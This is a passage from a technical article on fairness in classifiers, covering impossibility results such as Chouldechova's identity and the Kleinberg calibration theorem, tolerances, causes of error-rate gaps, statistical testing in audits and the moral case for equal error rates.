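| Error | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Precision (1 − FDR) | 0.875 | 0.636 |
| FOR | 0.25 | 0.077 |
| FN : FP | 3 : 1 | 3 : 4 |

The errors differ by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which matches the formula. Equalized odds and equal accuracy can both hold only if the base rates are equal or FPR equals FNR. In the parole example from Berk and colleagues, FPR and FNR are both 0.40 for men and for women, so accuracy is 60% for both groups, although a larger share of the men fail.

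If separation holds and the shared ROC curve is continuous, some threshold makes FPR equal to FNR. As the threshold falls, the FPR rises from 0 to 1 and the FNR drops from 1 to 0, so they must cross. But requiring that threshold prevents decision-makers from weighing the two errors differently. A court that considers a wrongful detention much worse than a wrongful release would want a higher threshold, and accuracy would then differ between the groups.

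### Chouldechova's identity

Precision in the table differs far more than accuracy does. A positive label is right 88% of the time in A and 64% of the time in B. To see why, write the numbers of true and false positives in a group of N people as

TP = N·p·(1 − FNR) and FP = N·(1 − p)·FPR.

Precision, or PPV, is TP / (TP + FP), so FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Substituting the two expressions and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS results:

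FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV, FPR and FNR, everything in this equation except p/(1 − p) is the same for both. Their base rates must then be equal too, unless the classifier makes no false positives or finds no true positives. Prediction need not be perfect for this exception to apply. For example, a test that never gives a false alarm but misses 30% of positives in each group has equal PPVs and satisfies equalized odds, whatever the base rates. Requiring equal FORs as well rules this test out when base rates differ, because a useful classifier that satisfies equalized odds can then have equal FORs only if it makes no false negatives.

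The identity guarantees a gap in error rates but doesn't determine whether it appears in the FPR, the FNR or both. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 60% for both races in ProPublica's data, where the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the FNR were also equal, at 38%, the FPR would have to be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If the FPR were equal instead, at 30%, the FNR would have to be 57% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. COMPAS equalized neither rate, with a higher FPR and a lower FNR for Black defendants than for white defendants. The identity explains why the two rates could not both be equal across races, but not why they differed in that direction or by that much.

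Any two of the three equalities can hold together. Makhlouf and colleagues point out, for example, that the conflict disappears if only the FNR and the PPV have to match, since the FPR can then vary with the base rate.

### Calibrated scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no labels. A similar result applies to scores that are meant to be probabilities. A score S is calibrated within groups if, for every score r and every group g,

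P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) = r.

A score is calibrated in the full sense if, in every group, it equals the rate at which people with that score turn out positive, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 do. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for a weaker condition, the version of sufficiency that applies to scores, which requires only that people with the same score turn out positive at the same rate in every group. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so they can meet only the weaker condition. If they meet it, replacing each score with the rate at which people with that score turn out positive would make them calibrated in the full sense.

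Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two, which they call balance, require that positives have the same average score in both groups and that negatives do too.

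The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, because in each set of people with the same score, the scores add up to the number of positives. Let x be the average score of negatives and y the average score of positives, which balance makes the same in both groups. Then, for each group,

(1 − p)·x + p·y = p.

This simplifies to x + y = 1 with a base rate of 0.5 and to 4x + y = 1 with a base rate of 0.2. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions.

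Suppose that a disease is more common in women than in men. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must then do at least one of three things: misstate the risk for at least one sex, give healthy people of one sex higher scores on average than healthy people of the other, or do the same for carriers. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the result also applies to a doctor's estimates.

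Separation implies balance, which concerns only averages, so calibration conflicts with separation as well as with balance. Matsui Smola and Smola extend this result to sufficiency. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if it predicts the outcome perfectly.

Equal base rates make the three conditions possible but don't guarantee them. In the example at the end of the section on AUC parity, both groups have a base rate of 50% and perfectly calibrated scores, which are 0.1 and 0.9 in one group and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. Positives have an average score of 0.82 in the first group and 0.52 in the second, so balance fails. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would restore balance, but the scores would no longer distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

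A calibrated score can give equal false positive and false negative rates across groups when a threshold is applied to it. The theorem is often described as ruling this out, for instance in *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023). In the earlier table with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, let each person's score be the share of positives among people in the same group with the same predicted label. In A, these scores are 0.875 for people the classifier flags and 0.25 for everyone else. In B, they are 0.636 and 0.077. The scores are calibrated, and a shared threshold of 0.5 still gives an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30 in both groups. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the average score of positives differs between the groups, at 0.69 in A and 0.47 in B. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 exactly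 when a calibrated score can produce a classifier with equal error rates.

Calibration doesn't conflict with AUC parity either. In an example from the previous section, scores equal to people's true risks had an AUC of 0.71 in both groups, although the base rates were 60% and 40%.

Calibrated scores can even have equal xAUCs when base rates differ. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5 and half of them are positive. In group B, 30 people score 0.8, of whom 24 are positive, and 40 people score 0.1, of whom 4 are positive. The scores are calibrated, and the base rates are 50% in A and 40% in B. Of B's 28 positives, 24 outscore A's negatives, and of B's 42 negatives, 36 score below A's positives, so both xAUCs are 6/7. The example is extreme, since the score does not separate positives from negatives within A, but it shows that the two criteria do not have to conflict as they did on the COMPAS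 data.

### Which sets of criteria can hold together

Defrance and De Bie asked which combinations of criteria are possible, whereas most results of this kind show which are impossible. They considered seven criteria for a yes-or-no classifier and two groups: equal FPR, equal FNR, equal FDR, equal FOR, equal accuracy, treatment equality and demographic parity (equal shares of positive predictions). They counted a set of criteria as possible if, for a range of different base rates, the entries in both groups' confusion matrices could still vary over some range. This excludes sets that can be satisfied only when the base rates are equal or some entry is zero.

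All 21 pairs of criteria are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. Defrance and De Bie call a possible set maximal if adding any other criterion would make it impossible. The twelve maximal sets are the five possible sets of three and seven of the pairs. The table lists the five sets of three and the condition each imposes when base rates differ. These conditions follow from the definitions of the rates.

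| Criteria | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal FPR, FNR and accuracy | FPR = FNR |
| Equal FDR, FOR and accuracy | FDR = FOR |
| Equal FNR, equal FDR and treatment equality | None; any two imply the third |
| Equal FPR, equal FOR and treatment equality | None; any two imply the third |
| Equal FPR, equal FNR and demographic parity | The labels are no better than guessing |

If two groups have the same FNR (conditional on the true label) and the same FDR (conditional on the prediction), they also satisfy treatment equality. Equal FNR makes FN/TP the same in both groups and equal FDR makes FP/TP the same, so FN/FP is the same too. In the earlier table, reducing B's FPR from 0.10 to 0.025 would raise its precision to 0.875 and change its ratio of false negatives to false positives to 3:1, both matching A's. But the error rate would then be 20% in A and 8% in B. When FNR and FDR are equal across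 groups, total error is proportional to the base rate, so groups with different base rates can't also have equal accuracy unless the classifier makes no errors.

When base rates differ, a classifier can have equal accuracy, equal FDR and equal FOR across groups only if its FDR equals its FOR. Defrance and De Bie found this combination of criteria numerically, but the condition is simple to derive. Let s be the share of a group that the classifier labels positive. The group's error rate is s·FDR + (1 − s)·FOR. When groups A and B have the same FDR and the same FOR, their error rates differ by (s_A − s_B)(FDR − FOR), which must be zero for accuracy to be equal. If s were the same in both groups, their base rates would be equal too, so FDR must equal FOR. For example, if 10% of positive labels and 10% of negative labels are wrong in each group, accuracy is 90% in both. With base rates of 0.5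 in A and 0.2 in B, the classifier still misses 10% of A's positives and 44% of B's.

Equalized odds and demographic parity are compatible only in a technical sense when base rates differ. Under equalized odds, a group's share of positive labels is FPR + p·(TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, these shares match only when TPR equals FPR. The classifier is then not useful, because positives are no more likely than negatives to get a positive label. Defrance and De Bie still count the combination as possible because the entries in the confusion matrix can vary.

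The seven maximal pairs are demographic parity with each of equal FDR, equal FOR, equal accuracy and treatment equality; equal FNR with equal FOR; equal FPR with equal FDR; and equal accuracy with treatment equality. Equal accuracy and treatment equality together mean that misses make up the same share of each group, and so do false alarms. If misses are 15% of each group and false alarms 5%, the FNR is 30% in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 75% in a group with a base rate of 0.2. Both groups would have the same number of mistakes per person, but an actual positive in the second group would be two and a half times as likely to be missed.

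These results show only that suitable confusion matrices exist. A given dataset may not contain enough information to produce them.

### When the rates only have to be close

Exact equality is rarely what anyone needs, so it matters how much a small tolerance helps. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that it helps a great deal. For FPR, FNR and accuracy, they derive the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that are available if each measure may differ between groups by up to γ. With base rates that differ by Δ, the share is

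4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ².

If γ is 0.05 and Δ is 0.2, 75% of all combinations of FPR and FNR can meet the tolerance. When both groups have identical FPRs and FNRs, the accuracy gap between them is Δ × (FNR − FPR), which has to be at most γ. Letting the FPR and FNR differ slightly between groups can offset up to γ more, so the FNR and FPR only have to be within 2γ/Δ = 0.5 of each other. The 75% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because half of all combinations are worse than guessing, and the formula doesn't show how easy it is to build a classifier with any of the others.

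Replacing accuracy with precision makes the problem harder. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula, but by numerical search they found many solutions with a tolerance of 0.05 when base rates differed by less than 0.2. Allowing small gaps also helps with the COMPAS base rates. If the FPR is 30% and the FNR 38% in both groups, precision is 68% in the group with a base rate of 51% and 57% in the other, a gap of 11 points. If the first group instead has an FPR of 33% and an FNR of 41%, and the second an FPR of 27% and an FNR of 35%, precision is 65% and 61%, and all three gaps are within six points. Both error rates are then higher for the group with the higher base rate.

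Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. They used an optimiser to look for a selection of people that kept FPR, FNR and precision close across groups, with precision capped at 70%. For a Ukrainian maths exam with base rates of 40% in rural areas and 28% in urban ones, solutions existed for selections of 5% to 90% of the sample. For a German exam with base rates of 27% and 9%, there were none. A smaller difference could also rule out solutions when the outcome was rare, as in a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of 4% for women and 11% for men. But the optimiser used everyone's true outcome, which a real classifier has to predict, so the successes show only that a solution is arithmetically possible.

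Allowing the criteria to hold only approximately helps less when scores are calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if their three conditions hold approximately, either the base rates are close or prediction is close to perfect. But their bound is loose. If each condition holds to within 5%, it requires only that the base rates differ by at most 32 percentage points or that the positives in each group have an average score of at least 0.68.

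Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact relation. Let d₁ be how much higher the average score of positives is in A than in B, and let d₀ be the same difference for negatives. For a calibrated score,

p_B·d₁ + (1 − p_B)·d₀ = (p_A − p_B) × (1 − (y_A − x_A)),

where y_A and x_A are the average scores of A's positives and negatives. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two gaps. A score that barely separates positives from negatives leaves it almost as large as the difference in base rates, and better prediction shrinks it. For the calibrated score with values of 0.875, 0.25, 0.636 and 0.077, y_A − x_A is 0.375, so the average gap is 0.3 × 0.625, or about 0.19.

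The average scores of A's positives and negatives would have to be at least 0.83 apart to keep both gaps within 0.05 when the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. With the COMPAS base rates, they would have to be at least 0.58 apart, which is still a lot to expect of a tool whose higher-risk label is wrong more than a third of the time. If the base rates differ by less than 0.05, even a score that simply assigns everyone their group's base rate keeps both gaps within 0.05. The conflict is therefore serious when base rates are far apart and prediction is poor, and it hardly matters when base rates are close.

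Criteria that are compatible with calibration are less affected when calibration is only approximate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) proposes a method for turning calibrated scores into labels with equal precision and equal false omission rates across groups. If the scores are miscalibrated by at most three percentage points, the groups' precision and false omission rates can each differ by at most six percentage points.

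The results above treat base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a classifier. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* constructs rules that satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when people respond this way, even if the groups differ in their costs and in how informative the evidence about them is. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the resulting behaviour, so such a rule must make the groups' base rates equal unless it produces either no false positives or no true positives.

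### The criteria in pairs

The table assumes that base rates differ across groups and that the classifier is useful but imperfect. "Equalized odds" means that FPR and FNR are each equal across groups at one shared threshold. Two of these criteria conflict only if at least one is separation or equalized odds. Among the remaining criteria, none implies another.

| Criterion | With separation | With equalized odds |
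|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Separation implies it | – |
| Equal FPR alone, or equal FNR alone | Separation implies it | Equalized odds implies it |
| AUC parity | Separation implies it | Compatible |
| Equal xAUCs | Separation implies it | Compatible |
| Equal accuracy | Only if FPR = FNR | Only if FPR = FNR |
| Equal FDR (predictive parity) | Only if there are no false positives | Only if there are no false positives |
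| Equal FOR | Only if there are no false negatives | Only if there are no false negatives |
| Treatment equality | Only if one kind of error never occurs | Only if one kind of error never occurs |
| Calibration within groups | Only if prediction is perfect | Compatible |

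## Why groups' error rates differ, and what a gap is evidence of

When groups have different base rates, unequal error rates can be mathematically unavoidable. But error rates can also differ between groups with the same base rate, even if the classifier's risk estimate is exactly right for every person.

The two groups from the end of the section on AUC parity have 1,000 people each. Half of group A has a 10% risk of a positive outcome and half has a 90% risk, while half of group B has a 40% risk and half has a 60% risk. The classifier flags everyone whose risk is above 50%.

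| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 300 |
| False negatives | 50 | 200 |
| False positives | 50 | 200 |
| True negatives | 450 | 300 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| FNR | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Both error rates are four times as high in B as in A because the outcomes of people in B are harder to predict. The classifier applied the same threshold to everyone and made the right decision for each person given the available facts.

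This is infra-marginality, which also gave the imaginary traffic officer unequal hit rates. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies, Goel and co-authors argue that when two groups have different distributions of risk, a gap in error rates may reflect those distributions more than the quality of the decisions. The gap alone can't show whether discrimination played a part.

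Error rates also depend on who is in the data. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that police could lower a risk tool's FPR by arresting more innocent people whom the tool rates as low risk. Suppose 60 defendants in a group would not reoffend and the tool flags 24 of them, an FPR of 40%. If the police arrest another 60 harmless people and the tool rates them all low risk, the FPR drops to 20%, but the 24 people are no better off and 60 others have an arrest record.

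A difference in base rates also contributes to the gap in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The group with the higher base rate has a higher FPR and a lower FNR at every shared threshold.

### Poorer evidence about one group

A person's risk depends on which facts we know about them. Suppose we learned more about group B from a new blood test. Five in eight of the people previously given a 60% risk turn out to have a 90% risk, and the rest 10%. Three in eight of those previously given a 40% risk turn out to have a 90% risk, and the rest 10%. Half of B then has a 10% risk and half a 90% risk, as in A, so both groups have error rates of 10%.

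In this version of the example, the whole gap came from not having the test. The earlier estimates of 40% and 60% were still correct given the facts available, so the classifier would have passed a calibration check. The infra-marginality argument therefore shows that the classifier didn't misuse its evidence, but whoever decided what evidence to collect may still be responsible for the gap.

Chest X-rays provide a real example of unequal evidence. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in them. Radiologists prefer images taken with the beam passing from back to front, because the opposite direction magnifies the heart. The model detected 59% of the enlarged hearts in back-to-front images, with an AUC of 0.90, and 46% in front-to-back images, with an AUC of 0.85. A group whose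 members more often had front-to-back images could therefore have a higher rate of missed diagnoses, even if the model treated identical images the same way.

Collecting more records of the same kind may not help. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. For one of the 12 hospitals, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy for white and Black patients but almost always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Choosing the data source with the most patients from a group, or the highest share of them, didn't reliably improve accuracy for that group.

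The cause of a gap also seems to matter to ordinary people. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary medical model. The participants did not equate fairness with equal performance, and their judgments depended partly on what they believed had caused the gap.

### Which gaps the best possible model would have

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which gaps between groups to expect from a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow. They used causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In some graphs the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, and in others the outcome causes the inputs, as flu causes a fever. Group membership is not itself a cause in these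 graphs, but unmeasured causes may differ between groups.

| Difference between groups | Direction of cause | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Facts cause outcome | How common each fact is | The risk for people with the same facts |
| Outcome shift | Facts cause outcome | The risk for people with the same facts | How common each fact is |
| Label shift | Outcome causes facts | The base rate | What positives and negatives look like |
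| Presentation shift | Outcome causes facts | What positives and negatives look like | The base rate |

Covariate shift occurs, for example, when one group smokes more than the other. Outcome shift occurs when the groups smoke equally but one also breathes polluted air that nobody measured. Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms in both. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but its symptoms differ between them.

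The best possible model is guaranteed to satisfy separation only under label shift, and only if it ignores group membership. In medical diagnosis, for example, label shift means that the groups have different rates of illness, but sick people have the same distribution of symptoms in every group, and so do healthy people. Any score based only on symptoms, even an inaccurate one, therefore has the same distribution in every group among sick people, and likewise among healthy people. A model that also uses group membership can account for the different base rates, which makes it more accurate but violates separation.

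One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations shows how large this effect can be. It has two equally large groups, with base rates of 50% and 10%, and one measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, these settings imply the following results for the best possible models:

| | Ignores group | Uses group |
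|---|---|---|
| FPR, base rate 50% | 8% | 16% |
| FPR, base rate 10% | 8% | 2% |
| FNR, base rate 50% | 28% | 16% |
| FNR, base rate 10% | 28% | 54% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 people | 139 | 114 |

Using group membership prevents 25 mistakes per 1,000 people, but more than half of the positives in the second group then go undetected.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a reweighted comparison to find out what explains a gap. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for young people and 80% for old people, and half the population is old. Its overall accuracy is 85%. In a group where 80% of people are old, its accuracy is 82%. Reweighting the whole population so that 80% of it is old also gives 82%, so age explains the whole three-point gap. If the group's accuracy were 76%, age would leave six points of the gap unexplained.

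An auditor can match the groups on the recorded facts, on the outcome or on the score. If the model ignores group membership, matching on the facts removes the gap in error rates under covariate shift, and matching on the outcome removes it under label shift. Matching on the score tests for sufficiency. It would account for the whole gap between the group with risks of 10% and 90% and the group with risks of 40% and 60%.

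An explained gap can still be a problem. If a model is poor at assessing old people because its training data included few of them, age will "explain" its poor performance in a group with many old people. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish this kind of failure from a gap that even the best model would have. Matching people on facts that almost reveal their group is also uninformative, because hardly anyone in other groups is comparable.

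They tested the method on Californian census records with two prediction tasks. The first was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with 950,197 people and base rates from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for white people. The second was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance, with 729,432 people and base rates from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people. For income, the recorded facts explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little. For insurance, the recorded facts generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded facts therefore seem to have different chances of having public insurance depending on their group, which suggests that the data leave out some of the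 causes.

### Wrong labels

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. In criminal justice, the record usually shows whether the police arrested someone, not whether that person committed an offence.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each group commit an offence. The police arrest all 400 offenders in group A but only 200 in group B, and they arrest no innocent people. A classifier trained on arrests flags 80% of the people the police later arrest and 20% of everyone else, including the offenders who are not arrested.

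| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested offenders flagged | 320 of 400 | 160 of 200 |
| Other offenders flagged | – | 40 of 200 |
| Innocent people flagged | 120 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| FPR measured from arrests | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FNR measured from arrests | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True FNR | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The classifier misses half of the offenders in B and a fifth of those in A, but an audit based on arrests would find that equalized odds holds. The classifier also flags 440 people in A and 320 in B, although the groups offend equally often. Wrongful arrests would cause a different error. If the classifier flagged an innocent person whom the police later arrested, the audit would count the flag as a correct prediction.

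In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar problem in American health care. A model used patients' health costs to estimate their future health needs, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had had less access to care. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) note that the model performed well overall and that the bias went unnoticed until after deployment. They suggest that a measure that doesn't rely on the labels, such as the share of each group the model selects, might have revealed the bias earlier.

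### Missing labels

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants who would repay, and loan officers approved 900 of them in group A and 300 in group B. A new model would approve 90% of these borrowers in each group, so its measured FNR is 10% in both. But suppose it would refuse 80% of the creditworthy people whom the officers refused. Its true FNR is then 17% in A and 59% in B, and the bank can't learn this from its records.

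How much damage this does depends on how the officers chose. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depended only on facts that the model also uses, the best model for the selected people still gives correct risks for everyone. Its error rates can still change in the full population, which has a different mix of people. If selection also depended on the outcome, even the risks may be wrong. Something similar could happen if officers relied on an interview that revealed how reliable an applicant was but was never recorded in the file.

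### Gaps produced by chance

Only positives count towards the FNR, and a large group can have few of them. In a group of 300 people with a base rate of 10%, the FNR depends on 30 people. If the classifier misses six of them, the measured FNR is 20%, but a 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%.

In the chest X-ray study, 1,696 test images showed a collapsed lung. The model's accuracy on these images was 95%, give or take one percentage point. But its estimated sensitivity to enlarged hearts was 39%, give or take 25 points.

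Chance also makes measured gaps too large on average when they are reported as absolute differences, for the same reason it inflates ABROCA. If two groups each have a true FNR of 20% and 30 positives, the average measured gap is about 8 percentage points. Among ten such groups, the average gap between the highest and lowest measured FNR is about 22 points. With 3,000 positives in each group, these gaps fall to about 1 and 2 points.

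Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k gaps with the smallest p-values significant. This limits the expected share of declared gaps that are due to chance, which is analogous to a classifier's FDR.

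Bissoto and colleagues found that sensitivity differed significantly in six of 17 groups, defined by attributes such as race, age or image type. Chance alone would produce about one such result at the 5% level. The model's sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 43% for white patients, while its specificity was 89% and 94%. The AUCs were almost equal (0.86 and 0.85), so the difference seems to come more from a shared threshold falling at different points on similar ROC curves than from worse ranking.

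An algorithm also searched for groups with unusual error rates. The true positive rate across the 15 groups it found ranged from 10% to 98%. These gaps are harder to interpret because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups. In the most extreme group, the model labelled nearly everyone positive, which guarantees a high true positive rate and a high false positive rate.

### Intervals and tests for rates and AUCs

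FPR, FNR, FDR, FOR and accuracy are all proportions, so standard methods for proportions work. The Wilson interval, which gave the range of 10% to 37% above, is a good choice for small groups. The Clopper–Pearson interval is more cautious and usually wider. A two-proportion z-test is adequate for comparing two groups when each has plenty of errors and correct classifications. Fisher's exact test is safer when the counts are small.

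The margin of error for an AUC has to be calculated differently because the pairs overlap. With 30 positives and 270 negatives there are 8,100 pairs, but each positive appears in 270 of them. For an AUC of 0.80, treating the pairs as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.01. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula, which accounts for the overlap, gives about 0.10.

DeLong's method does the same without assuming a particular shape for the score distributions. The bootstrap is another option. It repeatedly samples people from the data with replacement and recalculates the AUC each time. It should resample people rather than pairs, and keep all of a patient's X-rays together. For two groups that share no members, dividing the difference in AUC by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUCs, gives the statistic for a z-test.

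Shuffling group labels, as in Borchers's test for ABROCA, can also be used to test the largest gap among several groups. For the FPR and FNR, the test should shuffle labels separately among positives and negatives, so that each group keeps its base rate. The test is less suitable for AUCs because it assumes that the groups have the same score distributions, and groups can have equal AUCs even when their score distributions differ.

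### Three readings of a clean audit

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit that finds no disparity has at least three possible explanations, all of which produce the same printed result. There may be no disparity, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may be too small for the test to detect anything.

They tested an audit procedure on simulated patients with 16 diseases, so they knew which disparities were real. For each way of dividing the patients, they estimated the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

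minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n),

where n is the number of positives in the smallest group and 0.3 is an assumed rate. The gap here is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR.

| Patients divided by | Average gap | Positives in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
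| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.10 | 112 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because one racial group had so few positives. The test for age could reliably detect only much larger gaps, so its result doesn't show that the model treated age groups equally.

However, the formula is too pessimistic. The gap by disability was significant for every disease, even though it was well below the formula's supposed minimum. One likely reason is that the significance test pooled three simulated populations, while the formula seems to count positives in only one. The minimum is still useful as a rough warning, but a gap below it can be real and detectable.

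Roy and colleagues also tested a diagnostic meant to determine whether a disparity comes from the model or from wrong labels. It was right in all 144 cases with at most one cause when they specified which features to examine. They then gave it unrelated features in 48 cases where the model was the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and wrongly attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. In another 48 cases both causes were present, but the diagnostic could identify only one. They recommend that auditors publish, with every result, the features they examined and the smallest gap they could have detected.

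### How audits of clinical models are done

Matos and colleagues identified 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies relevant to clinical prediction. The preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), had counted 62 metrics in 41 studies. Of the 63 metrics, 48 compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they are vulnerable to biased labels. Thirty-three of the 63 depend on a threshold. Studies rarely reported confidence intervals for the metrics.

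The review recommends AUC parity if auditors also compare calibration. It advises against using cross-group AUCs until researchers have tested them further in medicine, and against using accuracy gaps, because they mix false positives with false negatives. Gaps in TPR and FPR can be informative if auditors report both, but the review advises against combining them into a single equalized odds figure.

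Only one of the 63 metrics, subgroup net benefit, was designed to measure whether a model leads to better clinical decisions. In its usual form, net benefit is

p × (1 − FNR) − (1 − p) × FPR × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold, for example 1/9 for a threshold of 10%. One study used a version of this metric to compare models of diabetes risk built on the records of 477,558 people in the UK. Including ethnicity as an input improved net benefit for Asian and Black patients.

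Other audits show how much a figure depends on the choices behind it. An audit of intensive-care models found higher FPRs for Black patients, women and older patients, but it used a threshold of 0.5 only for demonstration. Another audit compared AUCs for a widely used model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Most groups' AUCs were at least as high as the reference group's, but the AUC for patients of unknown ethnicity was 0.93 times the reference group's.

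Many models get no such check. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, found in a November 2023 search, and reported that none of them evaluated a fairness metric.

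## Whether fairness requires equal error

An audit can show that a gap in error rates is real and help to explain it, but whether the gap is unfair is a moral question. The usual argument for equal error rates has three premises:

- A classifier's mistakes burden people, for example by sending a defendant to jail who would not have reoffended.
- People with the same true outcome have equal claims not to bear that burden.
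- When people have equal claims, their risk of bearing the burden should not depend on their group.

If all three premises are true, defendants who would not reoffend should face the same false positive rate regardless of race. The argument does not support equalizing an error rate when the errors harm nobody.

The premise about equal claims is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that people with the same true outcome are entitled to equal treatment. *Fair Equality of Chances*, a conference poster, sets out the more general principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment must have the same expected benefit, regardless of group. This principle amounts to separation if the true outcome is the justification and the decision is the benefit, and to sufficiency if those roles are swapped. Insurance might fit sufficiency better, since drivers who pay the same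 premium arguably have a claim to the same expected payout.

### People who can't show that they qualify

A defendant with a 90% risk of reoffending may happen not to reoffend. It isn't obvious that this person had as strong a claim to release as someone with a 5% risk. The philosopher D. G. Grant, who defended equalized odds in 2023, avoids this problem by comparing people who are equally qualified when the decision is made. The qualification may be a fact, such as whether the defendant committed the crime, or a disposition, such as how likely the defendant is to reoffend. When it is a disposition, a positive is someone whose actual risk is above the appropriate threshold, whether or not they later reoffend.

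This changes the verdict on the two groups from the previous section, whose ordinary FPRs were 10% in A and 40% in B. If the estimated risks are people's actual risks, there are no errors in either group under Grant's version, because the classifier flags exactly the people whose risk is above 50%. But suppose everyone in B actually has a risk of either 10% or 90%, which the blood test would have revealed. Without the test, the classifier wrongly flags 37.5% of B's low-risk members and misses 37.5% of its high-risk members, while making no such mistakes in A. Under Grant's version, the missing test therefore makes the classifier unfair, but unpredictability that no test could remove does not.

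Grant's main worry is "evidentiary unfairness", where people qualify but can't prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans, so poor people who would do neither have trouble distinguishing themselves from their neighbours.

Nobody can observe a person's actual risk, so an auditor with a table of outcomes can't calculate Grant's error rates directly. Grant accepts that a procedure may be unfair in ways we can't fully detect. Grant's criterion also rests mainly on judgments about particular cases, and Grant leaves open why fairness requires it.

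### Priority for disadvantaged groups

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a prediction can be unjust regardless of how it is used. On their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. This gives priority to disadvantaged groups but does not require equal performance. A gap is acceptable if it favours the disadvantaged group, or if closing it would require a disproportionate loss of performance for the advantaged group.

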